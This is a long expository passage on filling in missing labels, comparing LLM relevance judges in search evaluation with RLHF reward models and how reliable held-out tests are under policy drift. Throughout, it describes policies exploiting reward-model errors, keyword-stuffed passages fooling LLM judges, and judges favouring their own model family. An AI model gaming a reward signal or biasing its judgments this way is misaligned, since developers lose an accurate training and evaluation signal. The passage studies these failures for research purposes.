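Human judging is slow and expensive, so some researchers prefer to have a model label what people have not. In search evaluation, the model predicts whether an assessor would have found an unjudged document relevant. In RLHF, it predicts which of two new responses people would have preferred. If the predictions are good enough, developers can label the policy's outputs at every stage of drift without collecting more human judgments. The main doubt is whether these labels add any information about human preference that the existing human labels did not already contain.

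### A classifier for each query

Büttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) tried this long before today's language models in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*. They trained a classifier on the documents assessors had judged, then used it to label the unjudged ones. One version was a support vector machine, which learns the word weights that best separate relevant documents from the rest. If assessors had accepted documents about dam failures that mention spillways and breaches, the classifier would probably label a new document with those words as relevant, even if no system in the pool had retrieved it.

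Using a model to supply the missing labels gave more accurate evaluations than bpref and the other methods tested. It helped most when judgments were plentiful but highly biased against some systems. This happens when evaluators remove a system's contributions from a deep pool, which leaves many judgments overall but few for the documents that only that system finds.

The method needs many judgments. Mollá, Amini and Martinez (2015) write in *Document Distance for the Automated Expansion of Relevance Judgements* that Büttcher's team reported the classifiers were limited when they had few documents to learn from. The classifiers can also learn a pool's bias. If Sabir's run had not contributed to AQUAINT, most of the relevant training documents would have been rich in title words, and a classifier would have learned to look for those words. But, like Sabir's run, it would also have learned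 which other words the relevant documents shared, so it might have recovered some of the 405 documents that only Sabir found.

### Language models as assessors

A language model has already learned a good deal about what makes a text relevant, so it needs fewer examples. In *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023) tested the extreme case, in which assessors have labelled only one relevant passage per query. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model the query, the known relevant passage and an unjudged passage, and asked whether the unjudged passage was as relevant as the known one. They used the probability the model gave to "yes" as the unjudged passage's score.

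MacAvaney and Soldaini tried this on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning collections. For a measure of the first ten results, when they counted every unlabelled passage as irrelevant, the tau with the ranking from full human judgments was -0.20, 0.42 and 0.40. When they filled in the model's scores, it was 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. The labels themselves were mediocre, and the model could not reliably find the less obvious relevant passages, so they advised against using it to estimate recall.

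Conversational search has larger gaps to fill, because what a user wants depends on the whole conversation so far, which systems interpret differently. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) left out one team at a time from two TREC collections, iKAT 2023 and CAsT 2022, and counted the judged documents that only that team had found. The average was about 18.6 for iKAT and 7.6 for CAsT. Most of these documents were irrelevant, but some gaps at the tenth turn of iKAT conversations included as many as eight relevant ones.

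The team then compared several ways of generating labels. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B an ideal answer as an example, and fine-tuned Llama on part of the human judgments. The table compares the models' labels with human labels on a held-out set of documents. Kappa measures agreement on single documents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tau compares the system rankings that the two sets of labels produce.

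| Labeller | Kappa, iKAT | Kappa, CAsT | Tau, iKAT | Tau, CAsT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one example | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, one example | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

On the complete pools, GPT-3.5's labels agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of about 0.24, but the system rankings they produced were close to the human ones, with a tau of 0.86 for iKAT and 0.90 for CAsT. GPT-3.5 tends to give higher ratings than people do, but if it labels the whole pool, this raises every system's score.

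Filling gaps in a human-labeled pool is different because only the new system gets the generous labels. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues removed a system and had GPT-3.5 label the documents that only that system had found. The more gaps the system had, the further it ended up from its true rank. When the labels came from Llama prompted with one example, the system stayed close to its true rank, even though those labels barely agreed with human ones. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues credit Llama's closer agreement with human labels, but only the fine-tuned version agreed more closely, and they did not use it to fill the gaps.

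A different explanation is that a labeller can choose the wrong documents and still mark about the right number as relevant. Suppose a new system has 20 unjudged documents, of which two are relevant. A labeller that picks two at random has an expected kappa of 0, but it credits the system with two relevant documents, the correct number. A labeller that finds both relevant documents and also marks six irrelevant ones has a kappa of 0.29, but it credits the system with eight. The study does not report how many documents Llama marked as relevant, so this is only a guess. But the example shows why a good ranking of systems is weak evidence that the individual labels are right. A reward model has to get individual responses right, because the policy learns from each one.

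The largest test of automatic labels at TREC so far used its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where systems find passages for a language model to use in its answer. Upadhyay and colleagues labeled the results of 77 runs with UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o. The resulting system rankings correlated strongly with those from human assessors. The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, but having people filter or edit its labels did not bring the rankings closer to those from fully human judging. The researchers concluded that automatic labels could replace human ones for comparing runs.

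### The circularity objection

Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of Büttcher's co-authors in 2007, rejects that conclusion. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), he argues that searching and judging are the same task, since both mean deciding which documents are relevant. Anyone with a model good enough to judge could use it to search. The model's labels also limit what the evaluation can measure. If the model is wrong about one document in ten, a system that is always right agrees with only 90% of the labels and scores below a system that copies the model.

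This is the circularity objection, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had raised a year earlier. It applies most strongly when a system uses the same model that judges it, but a system using a related model may share enough of the judge's mistakes to benefit too. MacAvaney and Soldaini left out models that judge without a human example because these "would clearly favor systems that use them for ranking".

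Charles Clarke, another of Büttcher's co-authors, and Laura Dietz replied to the UMBRELA study in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). They questioned whether agreement on current systems shows that a collection will be fair to future ones, and described a run built to exploit automatic judging, which scored much higher with the model's labels than with people's. In 2025 Balog, Metzler and Qin found that language model judges were significantly biased towards rankers built on language models and had trouble detecting small differences between systems.

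The judges can also make mistakes unrelated to shared models. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which inserting query words into irrelevant passages led language models to label them relevant. Training a system on such labels would reward it for finding passages stuffed with keywords.

One reply from defenders, suggested in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, is that the judge may be too expensive to use as a search system, or may have information that the systems lack. The paper concedes that the cost argument fails when the judge only has to reorder a few documents, which is now common. Another reply, in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024), is to keep people involved and use a model's calibrated predictions to guide which documents they judge.

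Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct reply in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. They returned to the 2007 idea and trained a separate classifier for each query on one assessor's judgments. For each query, they added a small set of trainable weights to monoT5, a neural ranking model. They wanted each classifier to fit its assessor's idea of relevance so closely that it would be useless for any other query, and therefore as a general search system.

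They compared these classifiers with five language models, including GPT-4o, on the 2020 Deep Learning collection. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers usually want to be at least 0.80. The other columns show Spearman correlations with system rankings from human labels, averaged over queries.

| Source of the missing labels | Agreement with assessors | Correlation, top 10 results | Correlation, top 50 results |
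|---|---|---|---|
| None (counted as not relevant) | -0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Prompted language models | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| One classifier per query | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

The classifiers were clearly better over the top 50 results. Over the top ten, the best language models were close behind, and several of the differences were not significant. Larger models and models that reason before answering did not reliably agree better with assessors. Gienapp and colleagues think this suggests that the hard part is knowing how strict a particular assessor is.

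They also found that the language models were too lenient, but towards all systems alike. This gives some support to those who defend using model labels. However, the systems dated from 2020 and could not have used any of the models that judged them, so the experiment could not detect much of the favouritism that worries Soboroff, Clarke and Dietz.

The classifiers were imprecise on text unlike MonoT5's training data, which matters for policy drift. MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO passages, which also make up the Deep Learning collections. On news articles from the 2004 Robust track, the precision of classifiers trained on 64 to 256 judgments averaged only about 0.70 to 0.75, so about 25 to 30 percent of the documents they marked relevant were not. Because the test documents all came from existing pools, the experiment also shows little about documents that every contributing system had missed.

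### A reward model is already a gap-filler

Search evaluators still argue about whether to let a model supply missing labels, but RLHF developers have done so from the start. A reward model learns from a pool of judged responses, and almost every score it gives while the policy trains is for a response outside that pool.

A reward model also has a harder task than the classifiers above. Each of those learned one assessor's judgments on one query, often from more than a hundred documents, while a reward model usually learns from many labellers and only a few responses per prompt. RLHF then uses the reward model to train the policy. Gienapp and colleagues forbid the equivalent use of their classifiers, which is to train or improve a search system, because the system would learn to score well with the classifier instead of finding relevant documents.

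In RLHF, a second model can correct the reward model's predictions about new outputs if it has information about human preferences that the reward model lacks.

### AI feedback

The most common approach is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the policy's responses and developers train on its choices. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI in 2022. People compared responses for helpfulness, and a model compared them for harmlessness using written principles.

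In 2023 Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. On summarisation, people preferred the AI-feedback policy over the initial policy 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy over the initial policy 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose each about equally often. On a harmlessness task, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses as harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy.

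A reward model goes stale as the policy drifts, whether people or an AI labelled its data. The Google team therefore also tried a version with no reward model, where the language model scored each new response during training. This version did better than the one that used a reward model trained on AI labels.

The human information in AI feedback comes from the written principles and from whatever the judge learned about people in training. This may include a great deal that a particular preference dataset lacks. A judge trained on thousands of medical texts could detect a dangerous error that a reward model trained on 30,000 chat comparisons would miss. But nobody has checked how people react to the policy's new outputs. If the policy develops a habit that people would dislike but the judge doesn't penalize, more AI labels will reinforce it.

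### Pseudo-labels from the policy's own answers

Reward Learning on Policy, which Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024, updates the reward model with unlabelled samples from the current policy, without an outside judge. One version samples several answers to each prompt and groups similar ones. If one group is clearly the largest, the method creates a pair in which an answer from that group is preferred to an answer from outside it. These invented preferences are called pseudo-labels.

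The reasoning is that a model's most common answer is more likely to be right than its unusual ones. This is often true for arithmetic but less plausible for advice or fiction, where the most common answer may just be the blandest. The method adds new information about what the policy tends to write, but none about what people prefer.

Search researchers have tested a similar assumption. In *Using supervised machine learning to automatically build relevance judgments*, Makary, Oakes and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers without any human judgments. In one version, they labelled a document relevant if at least 75% or 80% of systems had retrieved it, and irrelevant if it was among those retrieved by the fewest systems. The classifiers then labelled the rest. Across three TREC collections and several variants, Kendall's tau between the resulting system rankings and the human-judged rankings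 was between 0.41 and 0.59, so between a fifth and a third of system pairs were in the wrong order.

MacAvaney and Soldaini report that, according to critics, such methods measure popularity instead of performance. Under Makary's labelling rule, the 405 relevant documents that only Sabir's run found would probably have been used as examples of irrelevant ones. Pseudo-labelling could likewise mark a drifted policy's rare but better answers as worse.

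### MetaRM

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, published in 2025, propose a method called MetaRM that does not label the new outputs at all. They had noticed that as the policy drifts, the reward model gives its responses to the same prompt increasingly similar scores. MetaRM retrains the reward model on the original labelled pairs in a way that should help it to tell the new responses apart. Each training step has four parts:

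1. Take several of the current policy's responses to a prompt and measure how far apart their scores are, by averaging σ(|r(A) − r(B)|) over all pairs.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's parameters to increase that average.
3. With the adjusted parameters, calculate the usual loss on a batch of human-labelled pairs and the change that would reduce it.
4. Apply that change to the original parameters.

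This gives more influence to labelled pairs that teach the reward model about differences also found among the new responses. Suppose some pairs teach it to prefer accurate answers and others teach it to prefer polite ones. If the new responses are all polite but differ in accuracy, the pairs about accuracy should count for more.

The average in step 1 uses the absolute difference between scores, so it is the same whichever response scores higher. If the reward model gives a padded answer 2.1 and a clear one 2.0, widening the gap makes the mistake worse. Only the old labels can reverse the order, and they may contain no information about that kind of padding. MetaRM therefore uses the information in the original pairs differently, as importance weighting does, but adds no new information about human preference.

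The team tested MetaRM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over several rounds, sampling new responses from the latest policy each time. People compared each round's policy with the initial model on 100 prompts per dataset. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, MetaRM's policies won 44% of comparisons after the first round, 65% after the second, 69% after the third and 65% after the fourth. On summaries, the win rate rose from 54% to 77% by the fourth round, then fell to 69% in the fifth. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

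The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO. On summaries, people preferred MetaRM 54% of the time and PPO 27%, with the rest ties. However, the published comparisons omit an ordinary reward model retrained for the same number of rounds, so some of the gain may come from repetition. Performance fell after a peak on all three datasets. But with only 100 prompts, the margin of error is nearly ten points, so it is hard to be sure when progress stopped.

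Shrinking score differences also may not mean the reward model has failed. PPO made the policy's responses much less diverse in the same experiments. On the helpfulness data, an index of similarity between responses rose from 0.04 to 0.29. If the policy writes nearly the same answer twice, a good reward model should give both nearly the same score.

### Judges that favour their relatives

AI feedback is the only one of these three methods that can add knowledge from outside the preference dataset, so the judge's independence matters a great deal. A model that rates its own answers highly may be right about them. In 2025 Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on tasks whose answers a program could check. Stronger models often preferred their own answers for good reason. But models also tended to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong, and this tendency was more pronounced in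 stronger models, although they were wrong less often. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the problem.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues (also in 2025) used human ratings to separate bias from quality in a study of nine judges and more than 5,000 responses. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own responses and those of other models from their family higher than the human ratings justified.

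Favouritism can also pass through training data. In 2025, Li, Sun and colleagues described "preference leakage", where a judge favours models trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. This is a problem for RLHF because developers often use the same strong model to write training examples and to label preferences. Also in 2025, Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

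Policy drift can make the problem worse. A policy trained on a judge's preferences may begin to write more like that judge, even if it started as an unrelated model. Its scores would then rise partly because of this resemblance. Using a judge from another company helps at the start, but it does not prevent the policy from learning that judge's preferences.

### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

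Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's labels without trusting them. Developers have the model label a large sample of outputs and have people label a small random part. They then use the small sample to measure how far the model's average is from people's, and correct the large sample's average by that amount:

corrected estimate = model's average on the large sample + (people's average − model's average on the small sample)

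Suppose a new policy beats the old one on 70% of 10,000 outputs, according to a judge model. On 200 other outputs from the new policy, the judge's labels give a win rate of 72% and human labels give 60%. The judge overestimates the win rate by 12 points on the small sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58%.

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and people disagree, which the three percentages do not show. Assume that among the 200 outputs, the judge reports a win where people see a loss in 30 cases, and the reverse in six. The difference between their labels then has a variance of 0.18 − 0.12², or 0.166. If all the outputs are independent random samples, the standard error is

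√(0.166/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.029

where 0.21 is the variance of the judge's labels on the large sample. The 95% margin is therefore about 5.7 points, and the true win rate is probably between 52% and 64%. The judge's uncorrected figure of 70% has a margin of less than one point but is almost certainly wrong.

With the 200 human labels alone, the estimate would be 60%, give or take 6.8 points. Adding the judge's labels reduces the uncertainty about as much as 80 more human labels would. Labelling another million outputs with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled sample.

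A less accurate judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and people disagreed on 80 of the 200 outputs, with the same 12-point gap, the margin would be 8.7 points, and developers would get a smaller margin by ignoring the judge. In this example, the judge has to agree with people about three-quarters of the time to improve the estimate, which is slightly more often than InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another. A refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the original 36 disagreements, the best weight is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 58.7% and a margin of 5.3 points.

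Oosterhuis and colleagues applied the method to search evaluation in 2024. They used a small set of human relevance judgments to put confidence intervals around scores computed from a language model's labels. These intervals reflected both the model's bias and random variation better than bootstrapping, a standard method that resamples the data. The researchers also developed intervals that can vary by query and document, so evaluators can see where the model's labels are least certain.

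Later work suggests that model labels reduce the need for human labels, but only to a limited extent. Boyeau and colleagues reported in 2024 that combining GPT-4's labels with human ones was as useful as collecting up to 50% more human labels. In the same year, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. RLHF developers will probably face this limit when they train a policy to be better than any available judge.

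The correction also applies only to the policy whose outputs people labelled. If further training leads the policy to write more confident errors, the judge could overrate it by 20 points instead of 12, and developers would need another 200 labels to find out. Collecting those labels takes far less work than labelling a new preference dataset, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how good each version of the policy is.

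This correction improves the training signal much less. Taking 12 points off every response's score would not change what the policy learns. To improve the reward, developers must learn which kinds of response the judge overrates. If the 200 labelled outputs fall evenly into ten kinds, there are only 20 of each, and the estimate of the judge's bias for any one kind has a margin of error of about 18 points.

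## Whether tests on the labelled data can reveal the failure

People who keep using old preference labels usually defend them with a test. They train the reward model on some of the labelled pairs and check how often it scores the preferred response higher in the remaining pairs. People who want fresh labels reply that a reward model can pass this test and still fail on the current policy's outputs.

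### What held-out pairs measure

Held-out pairs are a random sample of the dataset, so they contain each kind of response in about the same proportions as the training pairs. They show whether the reward model has learned something general from the labels or only memorised them. They reveal little about kinds of response that are rare in the dataset, even if the policy later produces those responses often.

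Suppose an odd format appears in one of every thousand of the initial policy's answers, and so in about 0.2% of pairs of those answers. If people always dislike the format and the reward model always prefers it, about four of 2,000 held-out pairs would show the mistake. A reward model with 72% accuracy on the other pairs would lose about 0.14 percentage points, while chance alone can move the measured accuracy by two points either way.

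Tang and colleagues' bound on a reward model's error multiplies the model's typical error on the labelled distribution by the coverage factor C. A held-out test gives no information about C. It also measures the typical error only indirectly, because a label records which of two responses was better, not the true reward of either.

### Low error and high regret

In 2024 Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a reward model's low error on the labelled distribution does not guarantee a good policy after training. They measured how good a policy is by its regret, the gap between its true reward and the best possible, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

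The theorem applies when a bad policy's outputs are rare in the labelled data. If everything that policy would write has a total probability below ε under the labelled distribution, then some reward model has an average error below ε on that distribution, measured as a share of the range of true rewards, and still ranks the bad policy as the best possible. One such reward model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's outputs, which it gives the highest possible reward. It is wrong on less than ε of the data, by at most the full range.

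If the labelled distribution gives every possible response some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. For a single prompt, the regret from simply maximising the reward model's score is at most the error, ε, divided by the probability of the rarest response. But the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations, of which about 10^113 are possible, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10^-113. To guarantee a regret below one half, the error would have to be smaller than that, which no test could confirm.

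A KL penalty does not remove the problem if the bad response is rare enough under the initial policy. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the reward model scored the odd format one point higher than ordinary answers, and the format's share of answers rose from 0.1% to 96%. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but answers in the odd format have a true reward of 0 and it scores them 2. Its average error on the initial policy's answers is 0.002, but the shift to 96% lowers the average true reward from 0.999 to 0.04.

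Overrating is harder to detect when the format is rarer. For a format to grow from one in a thousand answers to half of them, the reward model has to overrate it by about 1.7 points. If the format starts at one in a million, the figure is 2.4 points, but the average error is about 700 times smaller.

The theorem shows that such reward models exist, not that ordinary training produces them. It also concerns the policy that training would eventually reach, and real training stops earlier. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified kind of policy that wrong rewards barely affect training if the responses concerned are improbable enough at the start. The proof requires their initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A short training run might therefore never reach a flaw that a longer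 one exploits, although the reward model's held-out accuracy is the same in both.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

The theorem does not show how often accurate reward models produce bad policies in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each one in turn as the gold reward model and measured how accurately the other nine predicted its preferences on RewardBench. They then trained a policy against each of the nine and compared how much of the possible gain in gold score each policy achieved.

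The Spearman correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model only picks the best of several responses, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts success, because flipping labels at random mostly makes reward models noisier, while real ones also differ in the systematic errors they have learned.

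Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. At 75% accuracy, each extra point of score would bring, on average, half a point of true reward, so more optimisation would still raise the true reward, only more slowly than the score. Some of their pairs of gold and trained reward models behaved roughly like this, but in others with similar accuracy, the gold score fell as optimisation continued.

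They replaced the benchmark's responses with ones from the model they were about to train. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for PPO, which is within the noise. These responses came from the policy before training, so they were no closer to what it would write after drifting, and the result may not count against fresh labels collected later. For PPO, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs set a very good response against a middling one, which is closer to the comparisons a reward model makes late in training.

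In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences, then collected 12,190 votes on the copies from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama in these votes, though within the margin of error.

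Accuracy on a large set of human preferences correlated at 0.77 with the votes, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. With only nine reward models, the true correlation for accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had tried many measures. The experiment also involved almost no drift on the reward models' side, since every response they scored came from the original Llama.

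Frick and colleagues also checked how well each reward model ranked 20 existing language models. A reward model's ability to do this had almost no relation to the quality of the policy trained with it. Search evaluators, by contrast, mainly want a test collection to rank systems correctly.

### RewardBench 2 and later tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link on a larger scale. In its best-of-n test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage model. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

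Best-of-n is a mild test, though, because choosing the best of 16 responses makes any response at most 16 times as likely as before, so C cannot exceed 4. PPO has no such limit, and the benchmark predicted its results much less well. The team trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, provided the reward model matched the policy.

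When the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, performance dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Even a small mismatch could cause this. The reward models that failed started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same Llama 3.1 base model as the Tulu policy. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. The team found the same weakness in other benchmarks and advised developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

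These results make the gain from HelpSteer3-Preference harder to generalise, because that reward model and its policy both started from the same Llama model. The PPO scores in *RewardBench 2* may also be higher than a developer could expect, because the paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. A developer who watches only the reward model's score would not know when to stop training.

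*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on Arena Hard. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The team then trained two identical 8-billion-parameter policies, one with each reward model. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

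Lai and colleagues traced the difference to correct choices made for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a bad presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer but gives the answer's bullet points as the reason. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. A held-out test counts such choices as correct because sympathy and bullet points go together in the labelled pair. That changes once a policy learns to produce bullet points without the sympathy. The evidence is limited because it covers only two reward models and relies on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge the reasons. But training reward models on their reasons as well as their choices also led to better policies, which supports the explanation.

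Shang and colleagues tried to adjust the accuracy measure for how much harm each mistake would do in training. Some mistakes help, because the policy is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre but common response if the reward model scores it too low. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. Tests seem to predict results better when they resemble the intended use, as Wen and colleagues also found when they varied the prompts.

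A policy that performs well is limited evidence that the reward model used to train it is sound. McKinney, Duan and colleagues showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward function can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch.

### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar text

Researchers can also shift the test pairs on purpose. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are correct. If the model gives its choices an 80% chance of being correct and 65% of them are, the gap is 15 percentage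 points.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses harmed the reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF, where the responses can drift while the prompts stay the same. LeVine and colleagues also tested random insertions, deletions and replacements of words, and found that the size of the shift mattered too. With mild scrambling of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence also fell, and calibration became better than on ordinary text.

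A drifted policy usually writes fluent text, so it is probably closer to the mild case, where the reward model makes more errors but its confidence drops little. But the reward model tested was small by current standards, and neither translating text nor scrambling its words closely resembles how training changes a policy. Good calibration on the old data would also be weak evidence that the trained policy will do well. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, calibration error had almost no correlation with the trained policy's performance.

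A reward model's accuracy can also fall because the test pairs contain a kind of text that people agree on less, even if the model itself is no worse. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) found that automatic measures of translation quality appeared to stay accurate on unfamiliar subjects until the researchers accounted for disagreement between human raters. On chemistry texts, the measures' agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between people. An accuracy of 70% is therefore good for a reward model if people agree on 73% of the pairs, but poor if they agree on 95%.

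### Whether a reward model treats policies alike

Machine translation researchers have a more direct way to measure unequal treatment. They usually test an automatic metric by its correlation with human ratings, but a metric can correlate well overall and still favour some systems. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2025), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, proposed measuring that favouritism separately:

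1. Use translations from all the systems to learn one rule that converts metric scores into expected human ratings.
2. For each system, average the converted scores and compare the result with the system's actual average human rating. The difference is its expected deviation.
3. Subtract the lowest deviation from the highest. The result is the metric's system dependence.

If the metric overrates every system by the same amount, the conversion rule corrects for it and the system dependence is zero. For XCOMET, a neural translation metric, the team found a system dependence of about 2.8.

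Developers could apply the same measure to a reward model by treating each stage of training as a system. Here is an invented example, with human ratings out of ten:

| Policy | Converted reward | Human rating | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6.0 | 6.1 | -0.1 |
| Halfway through training | 6.8 | 6.7 | +0.1 |
| End of training | 7.9 | 6.5 | +1.4 |

The system dependence is 1.5 points. The reward model scores the last policy highest, by 1.1 points, but people prefer the policy from halfway through training. A held-out test on the initial policy's answers would cover only the first row, where the reward model is nearly right.

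The measure needs human ratings of every policy in the comparison, so nobody can compute it for a drifted policy from the old labels alone. It also averages over each policy's outputs, so opposite errors can cancel out. If a reward model overrated an evasive answer and underrated a frank one by equal amounts, the policy's deviation would be zero even though training pushed it towards evasion.

### Checks that look at the new policy

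Other checks use the new system's or policy's outputs, and most of them need no new labels. In search evaluation, the simplest is to count the unjudged documents near the top of a run. If only one of the top ten is unjudged, precision over those ten can be wrong by at most 0.1. Average precision can still be wrong by more when the count is low, because it also depends on relevant documents that the run missed and nobody has judged. A high count is a reason to judge more documents, but it does not prove that the evaluation is unfair, because nearly all the unjudged documents may be irrelevant, as they were when TREC-8 was re-judged.

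The same count is useless for a reward model, because practically every response from a drifted policy is unlabelled. Developers have to measure how far the responses are from the labelled ones instead. If they know the probabilities under both policies, they can estimate C, and they should use the current policy's outputs to do it. Suppose a format has gone from one answer in a million to half of all answers. The labelled data will almost certainly contain no example of it, so an estimate from the labelled responses puts C at about 0.5, even though C can never be below 1. An estimate from the current policy's outputs gives about 500.

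If C is close to 1, the average error cannot be much larger than the typical error on the labelled data, though that typical error may be large. The reward model may still be right when C is large, but the old labels cannot be used to confirm this.

Some methods try to detect unfamiliar responses from the reward model's own scores, which is riskier. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, which treats a pair of responses as familiar when its rewards are high. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, it identified the translated one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But in RLHF, a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model gets high rewards, so the energy score would tend to class its outputs as familiar.

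Disagreement among reward models is a better sign of failure because it does not depend on how high the scores are. Agreement shows that the scores depend little on how any one model happened to be trained, though the models may still share a mistake.

The most informative check is a small sample of fresh human labels, but the result depends on which responses people compare. Once half of the policy's answers use the odd format discussed earlier, which people dislike and the reward model prefers, half of all pairs sampled from the policy will compare that format with an ordinary answer. The reward model gets all of these pairs wrong, so its accuracy falls from 72% to 36%. On the old held-out pairs, the same flaw lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

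If training continues until 96% of answers use the format, comparing the policy's answers with one another becomes a poor test. Only 8% of the pairs mix the two formats, so the reward model's accuracy climbs back to about 66%. With 200 labelled pairs, the margin of error is more than six points, so developers could easily mistake 66% for the original 72%. A better test is to pair each new answer with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt, because the reward model would be right on only about 3% of those pairs.

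A good result on 200 such pairs would rule out a large mistake that affects most of the new policy's answers, but not mistakes the labellers cannot see, and it would reveal little about uncommon behaviour. If none of 200 randomly chosen answers contains a particular trick, the policy could still be using it in up to about 1.5% of its answers, which is 15 times the share the odd format had before it took over.

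## Whether training against the labels makes the problem worse than in retrieval

People mostly use test collections to measure existing search systems. RLHF trains the policy to score highly on the reward model, so responses that the reward model overrates become more common. Errors that would average out in a measurement can therefore accumulate in training.

### Choosing by score

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). Developers sample 100 responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one.

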